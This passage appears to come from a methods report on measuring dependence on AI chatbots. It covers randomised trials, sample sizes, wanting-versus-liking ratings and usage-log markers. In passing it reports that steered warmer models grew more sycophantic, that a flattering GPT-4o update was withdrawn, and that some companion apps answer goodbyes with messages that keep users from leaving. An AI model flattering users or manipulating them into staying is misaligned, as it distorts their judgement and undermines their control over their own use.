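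Causation may also run in both directions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonely people were more likely to use chatbots for company, which may then have made them lonelier. Following people over time makes it easier to see which came first, but a third factor could still cause both. To find out what extra use does, researchers would have to assign it, for example by asking one group to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and another for thirty.

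The heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial also did not use the chatbot very much. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the five the researchers had asked for, and the most active averaged less than 28. The man in the earlier example, who spends an hour with his chatbot every night, is far outside this range.

An experimenter testing a restriction has to measure dependence in both groups, rather than infer it from time spent with the assistant. Suppose that people with version B spend 20% less time with it. The correlation between minutes and dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial could be used to calculate how much less dependent they are only if spending more time caused more dependence.

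### Attachment rose, but dependence did not

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked 89 of them to use one of four assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi) for at least ten minutes a day for social and emotional purposes, such as talking through a problem or trying to befriend the AI. The other 60 used the internet and AI as usual. Everyone completed the same scales at the start, every week and at the end.

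The analysis compared changes over time:

effect = (change in the assigned group) − (change in the usual-use group).

Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as news about AI or boredom with the questionnaires. Attachment, measured by agreement with a single statement about feeling attached to the AI, rose by 33 percentage points in the assigned group. Ratings of the AI's empathy rose by 26 points and the motivation to use AI for entertainment by 23. Chandra and colleagues did not report a significant increase on the weekly scale of dependence, which covered reliance, excessive use, damage to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control.

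Five weeks of emotional use appeared to increase attachment considerably but had little apparent effect on dependence, so the choice of outcome would have determined whether the experiment seemed to find a large effect. One explanation is that people can grow fond of an assistant without finding it hard to stop using it. Another is that attachment comes first and dependence takes more than five weeks to develop.

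Some of the increase in attachment may come from the design. People in the assigned group rated their assigned assistant, while the others rated AI in general. Someone just introduced to Pi has more room to grow attached to it than someone rating AI in general for the sixth time. Trying to build a friendship with the assistant was also one of the five suggested activities, so participants could easily guess what the researchers were interested in. However, the researchers repeatedly reminded participants that staff could read their conversations, which may have prevented more intimate ones.

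The lack of an increase in dependence is hard to interpret for a different reason. Chandra and colleagues had planned for 64 people per group, enough to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, conventionally called "medium". More than half of the participants used the four assistants no more than once a week when they joined. They probably had low dependence scores to begin with, and only a large change would amount to half a standard deviation.

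### The floor in the MIT and OpenAI trial

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the average score for problematic use, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.20 in week 1 (standard deviation 0.35) and 1.21 in week 4 (standard deviation 0.36). A participant would score about 1.2 by giving the lowest possible answer to nine of the eleven PCUS statements and the second-lowest to the other two.

The standard deviation is larger than the distance between the average and the bottom of the scale. This can only happen if most people score at or near 1 and a few score far above it. Dependence scores showed a similar but less extreme pattern, with an average of 1.45 and a standard deviation of 0.73 in week 1.

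If a restriction ended problematic use completely, every user of version B would score 1, the minimum. The average would fall by 0.21 points, or 0.58 standard deviations, which is the largest drop possible. A more realistic restriction might lower the average by 0.05 points. Researchers would normally call that a very small effect, at 0.14 standard deviations, but it would remove 24% of all measured problematic use, which would be a considerable success. The usual labels for effect sizes are therefore misleading when average scores are near the minimum. The 0.041-point difference for personal topics, which the trial could not distinguish from chance, would be about a fifth of all measured problematic use if it were real.

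How much the floor matters also depends on who takes part. Participants who are new to the assistant start near 1, so version A may raise their scores while version B doesn't, and the scale can still show that difference. If participants have used version A for years, the experiment has to detect a fall in scores, but most of their scores are already too low to fall much further.

### How many people an experiment needs

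The sample sizes in the earlier sections assumed an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*) at the 5% significance level. For a difference d between two averages, the number of people needed on each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d².

To be significant at the 5% level, a difference has to be at least 1.96 times its *standard error*, the typical amount by which chance throws off an estimate. The additional 0.84 raises the chance of clearing that bar from 50% to 80%. With the trial's standard deviation and a difference of 0.05 points,

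n = 15.68 × 0.36² / 0.05² ≈ 813,

or roughly 800 people on each version. The MIT and OpenAI trial had about 327 people in each mode and each conversation type.

An experimenter might care less about the average than about the few people with high scores. Suppose that 3% of people with version A score above some cut-off, and only 2% with version B. For two proportions the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800.

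With 3,800 people on each version, the experimenter would expect 114 high scorers with version A and 76 with version B. With 327 people on each, the expected numbers would be about ten and about seven. That difference could easily happen by chance, even though a reduction of this size would mean that a third of the most affected users no longer had such high scores.

### Making the experiment more sensitive

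The easiest way to reduce the number of participants a trial needs is to ask everyone the same questions before it starts as at the end. Much of the variation in final scores comes from lasting differences between people, and researchers can subtract the part that the first score predicts. If first and final scores correlate at r, the required number of participants is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, a trial that would have needed 813 people needs about 415.

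The published results suggest that this gain is realistic. Fang and colleagues' estimate of the effect of personal topics on problematic use had a standard error of 0.020. Without adjustment, two groups of 327 people with a standard deviation of 0.36 would have given a standard error of about 0.028. The squared ratio of these errors is also 0.51. Adjustment is more reliable here than in the analysis of heavy users, because random assignment has already made the groups comparable and the first score only has to reduce the noise.

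Recruiting heavy users, as Suh and colleagues recommend, helps even more. Suppose heavy users averaged 2.2 with version A, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and version B again removed 24% of the score above the minimum. The difference would be 0.29 points, and about 95 people on each version would be enough.

People chosen for their high scores tend to score lower the next time, even if nothing has changed, because some of them first answered in a bad week. With a retest reliability of 0.7, people who averaged 2.6 at screening would average about 2.2 afterwards without any treatment. That fall of 0.4 points is larger than the effect of the restriction. A company that moved its highest-scoring users to version B and surveyed them again would therefore see an improvement even if version B had no effect. Comparing them with similar users who kept version A corrects for this.

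All three trials told people to use a chatbot for a minimum time each day. This guarantees that they encounter what is being tested, but it interferes with measuring self-control. A participant who is paid to talk to an assistant every day can't sensibly say whether she has tried to cut down and failed. She also can't use it less if version B makes it easier to stop. Average use in the MIT and OpenAI trial was so close to the assigned minimum that many participants may have used the chatbot little more than they were asked to. An experiment on a restriction should let people use the assistant as much or as little as they like.

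The three trials lasted between three and five weeks. That may be long enough to become fond of a chatbot, but it is a short time in which to lose interest in hobbies or damage a friendship. If an effect of 0.05 points takes three months to develop and grows steadily, only about a third of it will be present after one month. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, detecting that third would take nine times as many people as detecting the full effect, or more than 7,000 on each version.

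Longer experiments lose more participants. Chandra and colleagues lost 25% in five weeks, when they paid people for each part they completed instead of offering a bonus for finishing. At that rate, an experiment that needs 800 people at the end has to start with about 1,070. The greater danger is that different kinds of people leave each version. In the experiment with 3,800 people on each version, if the restriction does nothing, 114 people in each group have high scores. If 38 of the high scorers on version B dislike it and stop answering questionnaires, losing that 1% of the group lowers the share of high scorers from 3% to 2%, which accounts for the entire effect.

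Dropout could easily distort an experiment on a restriction, because the people most attached to the unrestricted assistant have the most reason to leave when they are given the restricted one. Experimenters should therefore keep surveying people who stop using the assistant, and analyse them in the group they were assigned to.

### What no difference would mean

If the experiment with versions A and B finds no difference in problematic use, how much this shows depends on the *confidence interval*, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. With 100 people on each version and the trial's standard deviation, the 95% interval would run from about −0.10 to +0.10 points, so the restriction might have reduced measured problematic use by almost half or increased it by as much. With 800 people on each version, the interval would run from −0.035 to +0.035, and the experimenter could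 rule out a reduction of more than about a sixth. Experimenters should decide beforehand what reduction would justify the restriction, then check whether the interval excludes it.

Even a narrow interval around zero describes only the average effect. If one user in a hundred fell from 4 to 1.5, the average would change by only 0.025 points, well within that interval. Hedrih cites estimates that more than a billion people use large language models and other generative AI tools, and one percent of a billion is ten million people. Experimenters have to recruit people from that group to learn about it.

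The null result in the MIT and OpenAI trial is weak evidence about restrictions, because the researchers varied the voice and the topic but not how OpenAI had trained the model. A UK trial came closer to testing restrictions by varying how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. The scales can also miss other harms. Spending a month with a model as flattering as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew could distort someone's judgement without affecting their sleep, so replacing it with a better model might not change the average PCUS score.

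## Repeated ratings of wanting and liking

People can want something more and more without enjoying it more. Addiction researchers call the drive to seek an experience *wanting* and the pleasure it gives *liking*. Neither is a good sign of dependence by itself, because people usually want what they enjoy, and someone who stops enjoying an assistant may stop using it. It is more worrying when a user wants the assistant more each week but enjoys it no more, or even less. In the UK trial that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship, participants rated wanting and liking repeatedly over a month. An experimenter could collect the same ratings from users of versions A and B.

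### Where the distinction comes from

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that changed their minds. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet, much as babies do, and gape at something bitter. After researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas, rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But the rats still showed the usual signs of pleasure when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats seek food more without seeming to enjoy it more.

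In 1993 the two researchers built a theory of addiction on these findings. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to the drug and anything associated with it, and this sensitivity can last for years. Because the system drives wanting but not liking, desire for the drug outgrows the pleasure it gives. Some of the best human evidence comes from patients with Parkinson's disease. Up to 45% of those on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, sometimes leading to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients also take far more than the prescribed dose of another Parkinson's drug, L-Dopa, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

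The theory doesn't require liking to fall. Robinson and Berridge accept some blame for the common belief that it does, since a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking declining. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

They proposed the theory for drugs, but now think that some people become sensitised to gambling, food or sex without taking drugs. Brain-imaging studies of compulsive gamblers and binge eaters support this. Applying the theory to chatbots goes beyond this evidence, and ratings alone can't show whether the same brain process is involved.

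### Five doses of a relationship-seeking assistant

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) took this step in a trial at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings Meta has made public, and varied how *relationship-seeking* it was. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims feelings and life experiences, gradually discloses more about itself and acts as if it cares about the relationship.

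To control this, they used a *steering vector*. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model runs. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 16,000 examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking response with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of response more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The dose is the number λ in

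new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector.

The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model is ordinary Llama, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a dose of 0.28.

The researchers could have used written instructions instead of steering, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, and the steered model by less than 0.25. Within the range of doses in the trial, steering left most scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning within 2–5% of the original. But *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. People with a warmer version therefore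 probably got more flattery too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and flattery. This is less of a problem for an experiment on a restriction, because training on engagement signals could also increase both.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the population in age, gender and race, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 completed the study. Each participant talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the dose (about 400 people per dose), whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

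After every conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was. The likeability and engagement ratings measured liking. On Fridays, participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this *separation distress* and use it as their measure of wanting. A participant who completed everything gave 20 sets of liking ratings but only four ratings of wanting.

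### How the ratings changed

The table compares people on the two positive doses (relationship-seeking) with people on the two negative doses (relationship-avoiding).

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2, not significant | No significant change in the difference |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with relationship-seeking versions |
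| Perceived understanding | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Asked only before and after the month |

*Perceived understanding* combines people's feelings that they are connected to the AI, that it understands them, and that it is aware of their thoughts. In the trial, people became sadder about the conversations ending while feeling less understood. Kirk and colleagues argue that this combination should worry us. In a good human relationship, the early excitement also fades, but people understand each other better as they grow closer.

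Helpfulness ratings help distinguish harm from reliance that people value. The relationship-seeking versions were more engaging but no more helpful, so their appeal did not come from doing more for the user. If version B lowered engagement ratings but not helpfulness ratings, the programmer in the earlier example would probably lose little. If helpfulness ratings fell too, part of any drop in wanting might be because B was a worse assistant.

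A single conversation had no significant effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later (+1.3 points), but four weeks of repeated use increased it by 5.8 points. This suggests that the effect depends on repeated use and that a one-session A/B test would miss it.

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a dose of around 0.5 and were lower at 1, where people may have found the model's behaviour excessive. So a restriction that made a very relationship-seeking assistant only moderately relationship-seeking could increase attachment. An experimenter who compared only doses of 0 and 1 would also underestimate the effects of a moderate dose.

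None of this had a detectable effect on psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Kirk and colleagues stress that people gained nothing lasting from a warmer AI, but the same intervals rule out all but very small average harms over four weeks. People who talked about personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

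### Four profiles

Kirk and colleagues estimated two slopes for each participant, one for liking over the 20 sessions and one for wanting over the four weeks, and sorted people by whether each slope was positive or negative. They did this because averages can't show whether the people who came to want the AI more also came to like it less.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | Aligned engagement: 45.2% | Dependency: 23.0% |
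| Wanting fell | Satiation: 13.8% | Aligned disengagement: 18.1% |

If nobody's feelings changed and the ratings only varied randomly from week to week, each slope would be positive about half the time. About a quarter of people would then fall into each profile, including the dependency profile, so the 23% figure doesn't show that 23% of people were becoming dependent.

In the trial, 68% of participants had a rising slope for wanting and 41% had a falling slope for liking, so the data were not pure noise. But even if the two slopes were unrelated, 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would still fit the dependency profile. The actual figure was lower because wanting and liking tended to move together. The sorting also ignores the size of a change, so someone whose sadness rose by a tenth of a point a week could be in the same profile as someone whose sadness rose by ten points a week.

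Better evidence comes from comparing the randomised groups, because noise affects them all equally. The odds of being in the dependency profile were 1.28 times as high with relationship-seeking versions as with relationship-avoiding ones. The published figures imply that about 21% of people with relationship-avoiding versions were in the profile. The share with relationship-seeking versions follows from that:

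odds with relationship-avoiding versions = 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266,

odds with relationship-seeking versions = 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340,

share with relationship-seeking versions = 0.340 / 1.340 = 25.4%.

The difference is 4.4 percentage points. Dividing 1 by 0.044 gives a *number needed to harm* of 23, meaning that 23 people have to receive the treatment for one more of them to have the bad outcome.

This estimate is imprecise. With about 800 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.3 to 8.5 percentage points, so the number needed to harm could be as low as 12 or as high as several hundred. Kirk and colleagues report a p-value of 0.025 from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the direction they predicted. A two-sided test would give about 0.05. An experiment would need about 1,440 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting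 a difference of this size, according to the formula for two proportions in the previous section.

The evidence is stronger for people who had personal conversations with a relationship-seeking version. Their odds were 1.70 times as high as those of people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding version (p = 0.002), which corresponds to a rise from about 18% to 27% and a number needed to harm of 11. This comparison probably reflects AI companionship fairly well, but it combines the effects of the model and the topic, and a restriction on training would change only the model.

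Using the word "harm" also assumes that the profile is harmful. To find out, researchers would have to follow people with this profile and see whether they later sleep worse, neglect their work or try to cut down and fail.

### A good first impression can look like dependence

Suppose Ann gets a cold version of the assistant and Ben a warm one. Ann finds hers dull at first, but her engagement rating rises from 50 to 54 as she gets used to it. Ben is charmed at first, but his rating falls from 61 to 58 as the novelty wears off. Both become six points sadder about the weekly ending. Ben is put in the dependency profile and Ann in aligned engagement, even though their wanting grew equally and Ben still likes his assistant more than Ann likes hers.

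The engagement ratings in the example are invented, but they change at the average rates in the trial. Engagement fell by 0.17 points per session with relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 with relationship-avoiding ones, so the rise accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap between them. This rise could also explain part of the difference in dependency profiles.

This probably doesn't fully explain the trial's results, because separation distress also rose faster with relationship-seeking versions. The difference was small (0.61 points a week for each unit of λ) and only just significant (p = 0.045). An experimenter comparing versions A and B should therefore report the two slopes separately, along with the final ratings. If wanting rises equally in both groups, a difference in profiles is weak evidence of a difference in dependence.

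The sorting can also miss the cases that Robinson and Berridge consider typical. If a drinker's desire for alcohol rose sharply over ten years while his enjoyment rose slightly, he would count as a case of aligned engagement. Kirk and colleagues also used a continuous score, the slope of wanting minus the slope of liking, which would identify him. But this score gives equal weight to a point of sadness on a weekly question and a point of enjoyment on a daily one.

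A developer could game the profiles without making it easier for users to stop. If version A kept entertaining people in new ways, their liking would no longer fall. Many would then move from the dependency profile to aligned engagement, which would make the more captivating assistant appear safer.

### Whether sadness measures wanting

Robinson and Berridge distinguish wanting from the distress of withdrawal. They don't think this distress is the main cause of addiction, because people often relapse without it, sometimes months after withdrawal has ended. Being sad that conversations are over seems closer to this distress than to wanting in their sense.

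Wanting in their sense also tends to come in bursts, when people encounter something they associate with the drug. On a long flight, flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette until landing approaches. The man who takes his phone to bed might likewise feel little urge on a Friday afternoon but a strong one at eleven at night. He might even be relieved if his conversations ended, since he has been trying to stop. A question about sadness would then give him a low score for wanting, although his control is clearly impaired.

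People may not be aware of wanting something, in which case a questionnaire can't measure it. Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. The users said that both buttons were worthless, but kept pressing the one for cocaine more often. Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks because it can be unconscious. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes them as saying that it "need not have a conscious goal".

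The opposite error is to treat ordinary affection as a symptom. People are sad when a good holiday ends or a friend moves away. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard researcher who has studied users' grief after chatbot updates, says in Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but he sees a risk in leaving users exposed to whatever the company decides to do. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) summarises a critical review of 12 studies. The review found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

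Another problem is that on the first three Fridays of the trial, "finished this week" meant that the conversations would resume on Monday, but on the fourth it meant that they were over. Kirk and colleagues found that most of the rise in separation distress came in that last week. With four weekly ratings, a jump in the last one adds 0.3 times its size to the slope. If sadness had been flat for three weeks and then jumped by 6.4 points, the slope would have been 1.9 points a week, the same as the average in the trial. Some of that sadness may have been about losing the study rather than the AI, since the study paid £12 an hour and 93% of participants said they had enjoyed it.

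The ending was the same for every group, so the ending alone can't explain the differences between doses. But it does affect individual slopes, so it probably increased the number of people in the two profiles with rising wanting. An experimenter could avoid this by taking the last rating before telling participants when the study ends, or by analysing that rating separately.

The question about seeking AI companionship in the future may be a better measure of wanting, because it asks what people expect to do rather than how they feel about an ending. But it still relies on conscious desire, and a person may plan to return because the conversations did them good.

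### The choice to say goodbye

Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. After participants had finished everything else, the researchers told them that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and ending the study immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning them more.

After four weeks, 44% chose to say goodbye. They had reported more separation distress than the others (66 points versus 36). This suggests that the sadness ratings reflect something that influences behaviour and are not just careless answers.

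The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as in the single-exposure study, which implies that about 28% of people said goodbye after one session, compared with 44% after a month. The researchers describe this as "twice as likely", but 44% is only about 1.6 times 28%. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who stayed for four weeks may also have been more committed to the study. But dropout can't explain much of the gap, because the figure after a month would still be 40% if all 176 people who left early had stayed and declined to say goodbye.

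Politeness is a more plausible alternative. Leaving without a word seems ruder after 20 conversations than after one, even to people who wouldn't miss the AI. Some participants may also have been curious about how a machine responds to news of its shutdown. Researchers could test these explanations by offering a different final task of equal length, such as leaving a comment for the research team. If people who had talked to the AI for a month were also more likely to do this task, the goodbyes would be weaker evidence of attachment.

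The test did not clearly separate the versions either. Moderately relationship-seeking AI received the most goodbyes, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, and the overall difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was not significant (p = 0.39). Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions, perhaps because some had hoped for a warmer ending.

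The goodbye was one of the few moments when participants could choose whether to talk to the AI. The schedule set the number of conversations, so the trial can't show whether the people whose wanting grew would have come back more often if they could have chosen when to talk to it.

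## Return visits and other markers in usage logs

When people can use an assistant as they like, the company's logs record when they return, how long they stay and what they write. An experimenter comparing two versions of the assistant could use these records for every user, without relying on anyone's memory. But the logs contain little about why people acted as they did.

### Seven markers and how to compute them

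Most markers depend on what counts as a session. A session could, for example, end when the user closes the app or sends nothing for 30 minutes. If the limit were 10 minutes, someone who spends 15 minutes reading each answer would seem to start a new session with every question. Experimenters should therefore choose the rule before they see the data. The cut-offs in the table are only examples.

| Marker | Calculation | A harmless explanation |
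|---|---|---|
| Gap between sessions | Start of one session minus end of the last | The user asks short questions all day at work |
| Hazard of return | Chance of returning in the next hour, for users who are still away | The user thought of a follow-up question |
| Growth in session length | Average change in minutes per session from week to week | The user has learned to do longer tasks with the assistant |
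| Night-time use | Share of messages sent between midnight and 5 a.m. local time | The user works night shifts |
| Checking visits | Sessions under 30 seconds in which the user sends nothing | The user is looking up an earlier answer |
| Return after announcing an intention to stop | Time from the announcement to the next session | The user needs the assistant for a new job |
| Reopening after a limit | Share of limits or reminders after which the user is back within ten minutes | The limit came in the middle of a task |

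Visits to check the app, sessions that grow longer and night-time use roughly match three statements in the questionnaire that Suh and colleagues used. But a log can't show whether someone meant to open the app, or whether someone typing at 3 a.m. lost sleep or just slept later.

Young adults who told Milton and colleagues that they were dependent on AI typically used it several times a day, while those who did not typically used it several times a week. The first group was also more likely to report that their use had increased a lot. The researchers suggest that frequency and change over time may be better indicators of dependence than session length. But participants estimated their own use, and much of what the first group called dependence looked like heavy reliance. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people generally use ChatGPT more often, and for more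 kinds of task, the longer they have had it. Growth with version B therefore means little until the experimenter compares it with growth with version A.

### The hazard of return

The *hazard* is the rate at which people return at a given moment, among those who have not returned yet. If S(t) is the probability that a user is still away at time t, and f(t) is the probability density of returning at exactly that time, then

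hazard at t = f(t) / S(t).

With real logs, it is easier to calculate the hazard hour by hour. Suppose 200 people have just ended a session with version A.

| Hours since the session | Still away at the start | Returned during the hour | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 200 | 55 | 27.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 145 | 30 | 20.7% |
| 2 to 3 | 115 | 17 | 14.8% |

These figures could arise even if nobody's urge to return faded over these hours. They would result if 100 of these people had a 50% chance of returning in every hour and the other 100 had a 5% chance. The frequent users would tend to return first, so the people still away would increasingly be the occasional ones.

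This can mislead an experimenter even after random assignment. Suppose version B lowers the frequent users' chance of returning from 50% to 40% an hour and leaves the others' at 5%. More of the frequent users are then still away after three hours, so the hazard in the fourth hour is 12.0% with version B and 10.7% with version A. Version B would seem to bring people back faster, although it made nobody more likely to return. Comparing the share of people who have returned within a fixed period is safer. After four hours, that share is 56% with version A and 53% with version B. Averaging within each user first also prevents somebody with 200 sessions from counting 200 times.

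Some users will not have returned when the experiment ends, which makes the average time to return harder to estimate. Suppose one user returns after a day and another after 30 days, but the experiment stops after ten. The true average is 15.5 days. Leaving out the second user gives an average of one day, and counting her absence as ten days gives 5.5. *A Recurrent Neural Network Survival Model* (2018), which predicts when people will return to a website, points out that both shortcuts underestimate the average. The standard solution is to treat such users as *censored*, which means counting them as still away for as long as the experimenter can observe them and dropping them from the calculation after that.

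### Announced exits and break reminders

Returning after deciding to quit is closer to impaired control than returning in general. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examined what teenagers wrote about Character.AI. In 15 accounts (4.7%), they described quitting for a while and returning, often to the same or heavier use. In 60 (18.9%), they were frustrated with their own use, and often with being unable to stop.

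Logs capture a decision to quit only if the user states it in the chat, cancels a subscription or deletes an account. A user who deletes an account and opens another will look like one person who quit successfully and one new customer. A classifier that looks for these decisions in chats also has to distinguish "I'm deleting this app" from "good night". Some companion apps further complicate measurement by responding to goodbyes with messages that keep users from leaving.

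The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports on break reminders, a mild kind of limit. In nearly half of the teenage conversations in which a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work. However, if 12% of the remaining conversations would have ended each minute without a reminder, 47% would have ended within five minutes anyway (1 − 0.88⁵). OpenAI could measure the reminders' effect by withholding them from a random share of users. It would also have to check how many of the users who left were back ten minutes later.

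Reopening is easier to interpret if the user chose the limit, as in experiments with screen-time limits, because it then conflicts with the user's own plan. If the company set the limit, a student who ignores it halfway through an essay may still have good control over their use. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch, and over 80% of those who do have made at least one request related to learning. A long session therefore isn't necessarily a sign of trouble, though one such request doesn't show that the session was spent studying.

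### Two people with the same log

Clara is finishing a dissertation due on Friday. Dev role-plays with a fictional character. Their logs from Monday to Thursday are identical. Both have nine sessions a day, typically 50 minutes apart, and their sessions grow from 20 to 45 minutes. Both send 30% of their messages after midnight, and on Wednesday night both stay for 130 minutes. The table also gives their answers to three questions about that night.

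| | Clara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Intended time, asked at the start | 120 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time in the log | 130 minutes | 130 minutes |
| Overrun | 10 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Purpose | Dissertation | Role-play |
| Next day: would you rather have stopped earlier? | No | Yes, about two hours earlier |

Purpose is the least informative of the three answers. People can enjoy a planned evening of role-play and still go to bed on time, or stay up until two in the morning rewriting the same work email with an assistant. Stated intention is more informative, but people often underestimate how long work will take. If Clara had planned to spend one hour and a difficult chapter had taken two, she would have overrun her plan without losing control. Regret can also mislead, since she might regret the late night only because she should have started the dissertation in March.

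A large overrun that the person regrets the next day is much stronger evidence of impaired control. If Dev's nights often go like this, his control is impaired, and if he is also too tired to work, his use is problematic. An experimenter could compare versions A and B by the share of sessions with a regretted overrun. Clara's log would also change after Friday, but the programmer from the earlier examples uses AI heavily for her job, so waiting a few weeks would not change hers.

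Asking people how long they intend to stay may help them stop. The experimenter should therefore ask in only a small random sample of sessions, equally often with both versions, and never ask some users. If the users who get the questions have shorter sessions than the others, the questions are affecting the result.

### Why people come back

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, which compared Replika with word games, also followed up with participants four weeks after the trial ended. Of those who responded, 14 of 65 chatbot users (22%) had continued after the trial, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62%). At the follow-up, six were still using Replika and 26 were still playing the games. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would not form more of a habit than the games. In fact fewer chatbot users continued, and the difference is far too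 large to be due to chance.

In these results, voluntary return was almost three times as common for the New York Times's Wordle, Connections and Mini Crossword as for an AI companion. This is more plausibly because people liked the puzzles, which take a few minutes and are new every day, than because the puzzles are more harmful. A return visit may reflect enjoyment, usefulness, routine or a failed attempt to stay away, and counting visits does not distinguish between these reasons.

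The result doesn't show that companion chatbots are safe. The participants had signed up for a paid study, not sought out a companion, so few of them may have been prone to becoming dependent on one. Even if one of the six continuing chatbot users had been unable to stop, the overall comparison would look the same.

People who chose a companion app for themselves continue much more often. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Of these, 331 (75%) were still using chatbots. Users were more likely to continue if chatbots had been a larger part of their everyday life at the start (odds ratio 1.95). Neither using chatbots mainly for companionship (odds ratio 1.03) nor disclosing personal matters to them (0.85) predicted continued use. Long-term users therefore aren't necessarily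 the ones with the closest relationships to a chatbot.

Intensive use at the start was not directly associated with lower well-being a year later, after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start and use at the follow-up. It had a small indirect association (−0.03 standard deviations), because people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who did so a year later had lower well-being. Intensive users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the association between intensive use and lower well-being at the follow-up. Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots may displace human company. But they measured later use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so people who had lost friends or become depressed may have turned to chatbots as a result. Also, 63% of the original participants dropped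 out, although the main models of later use corrected for who had done so.

### What classifiers found in ChatGPT conversations

Logs also contain what people write, which may show more about attachment than when they visit. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed more than three million conversations without reading them. They used 25 classifiers, each a language model instructed to answer one question about a text.

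Five of the classifiers checked a whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. The other 20 detected specific signs, such as the user asking for support or the assistant calling the user "sweetie". To save computing power, a specific classifier ran only if a related broad one had flagged the conversation, so the specific classifiers could not detect signs in conversations that the broad ones missed.

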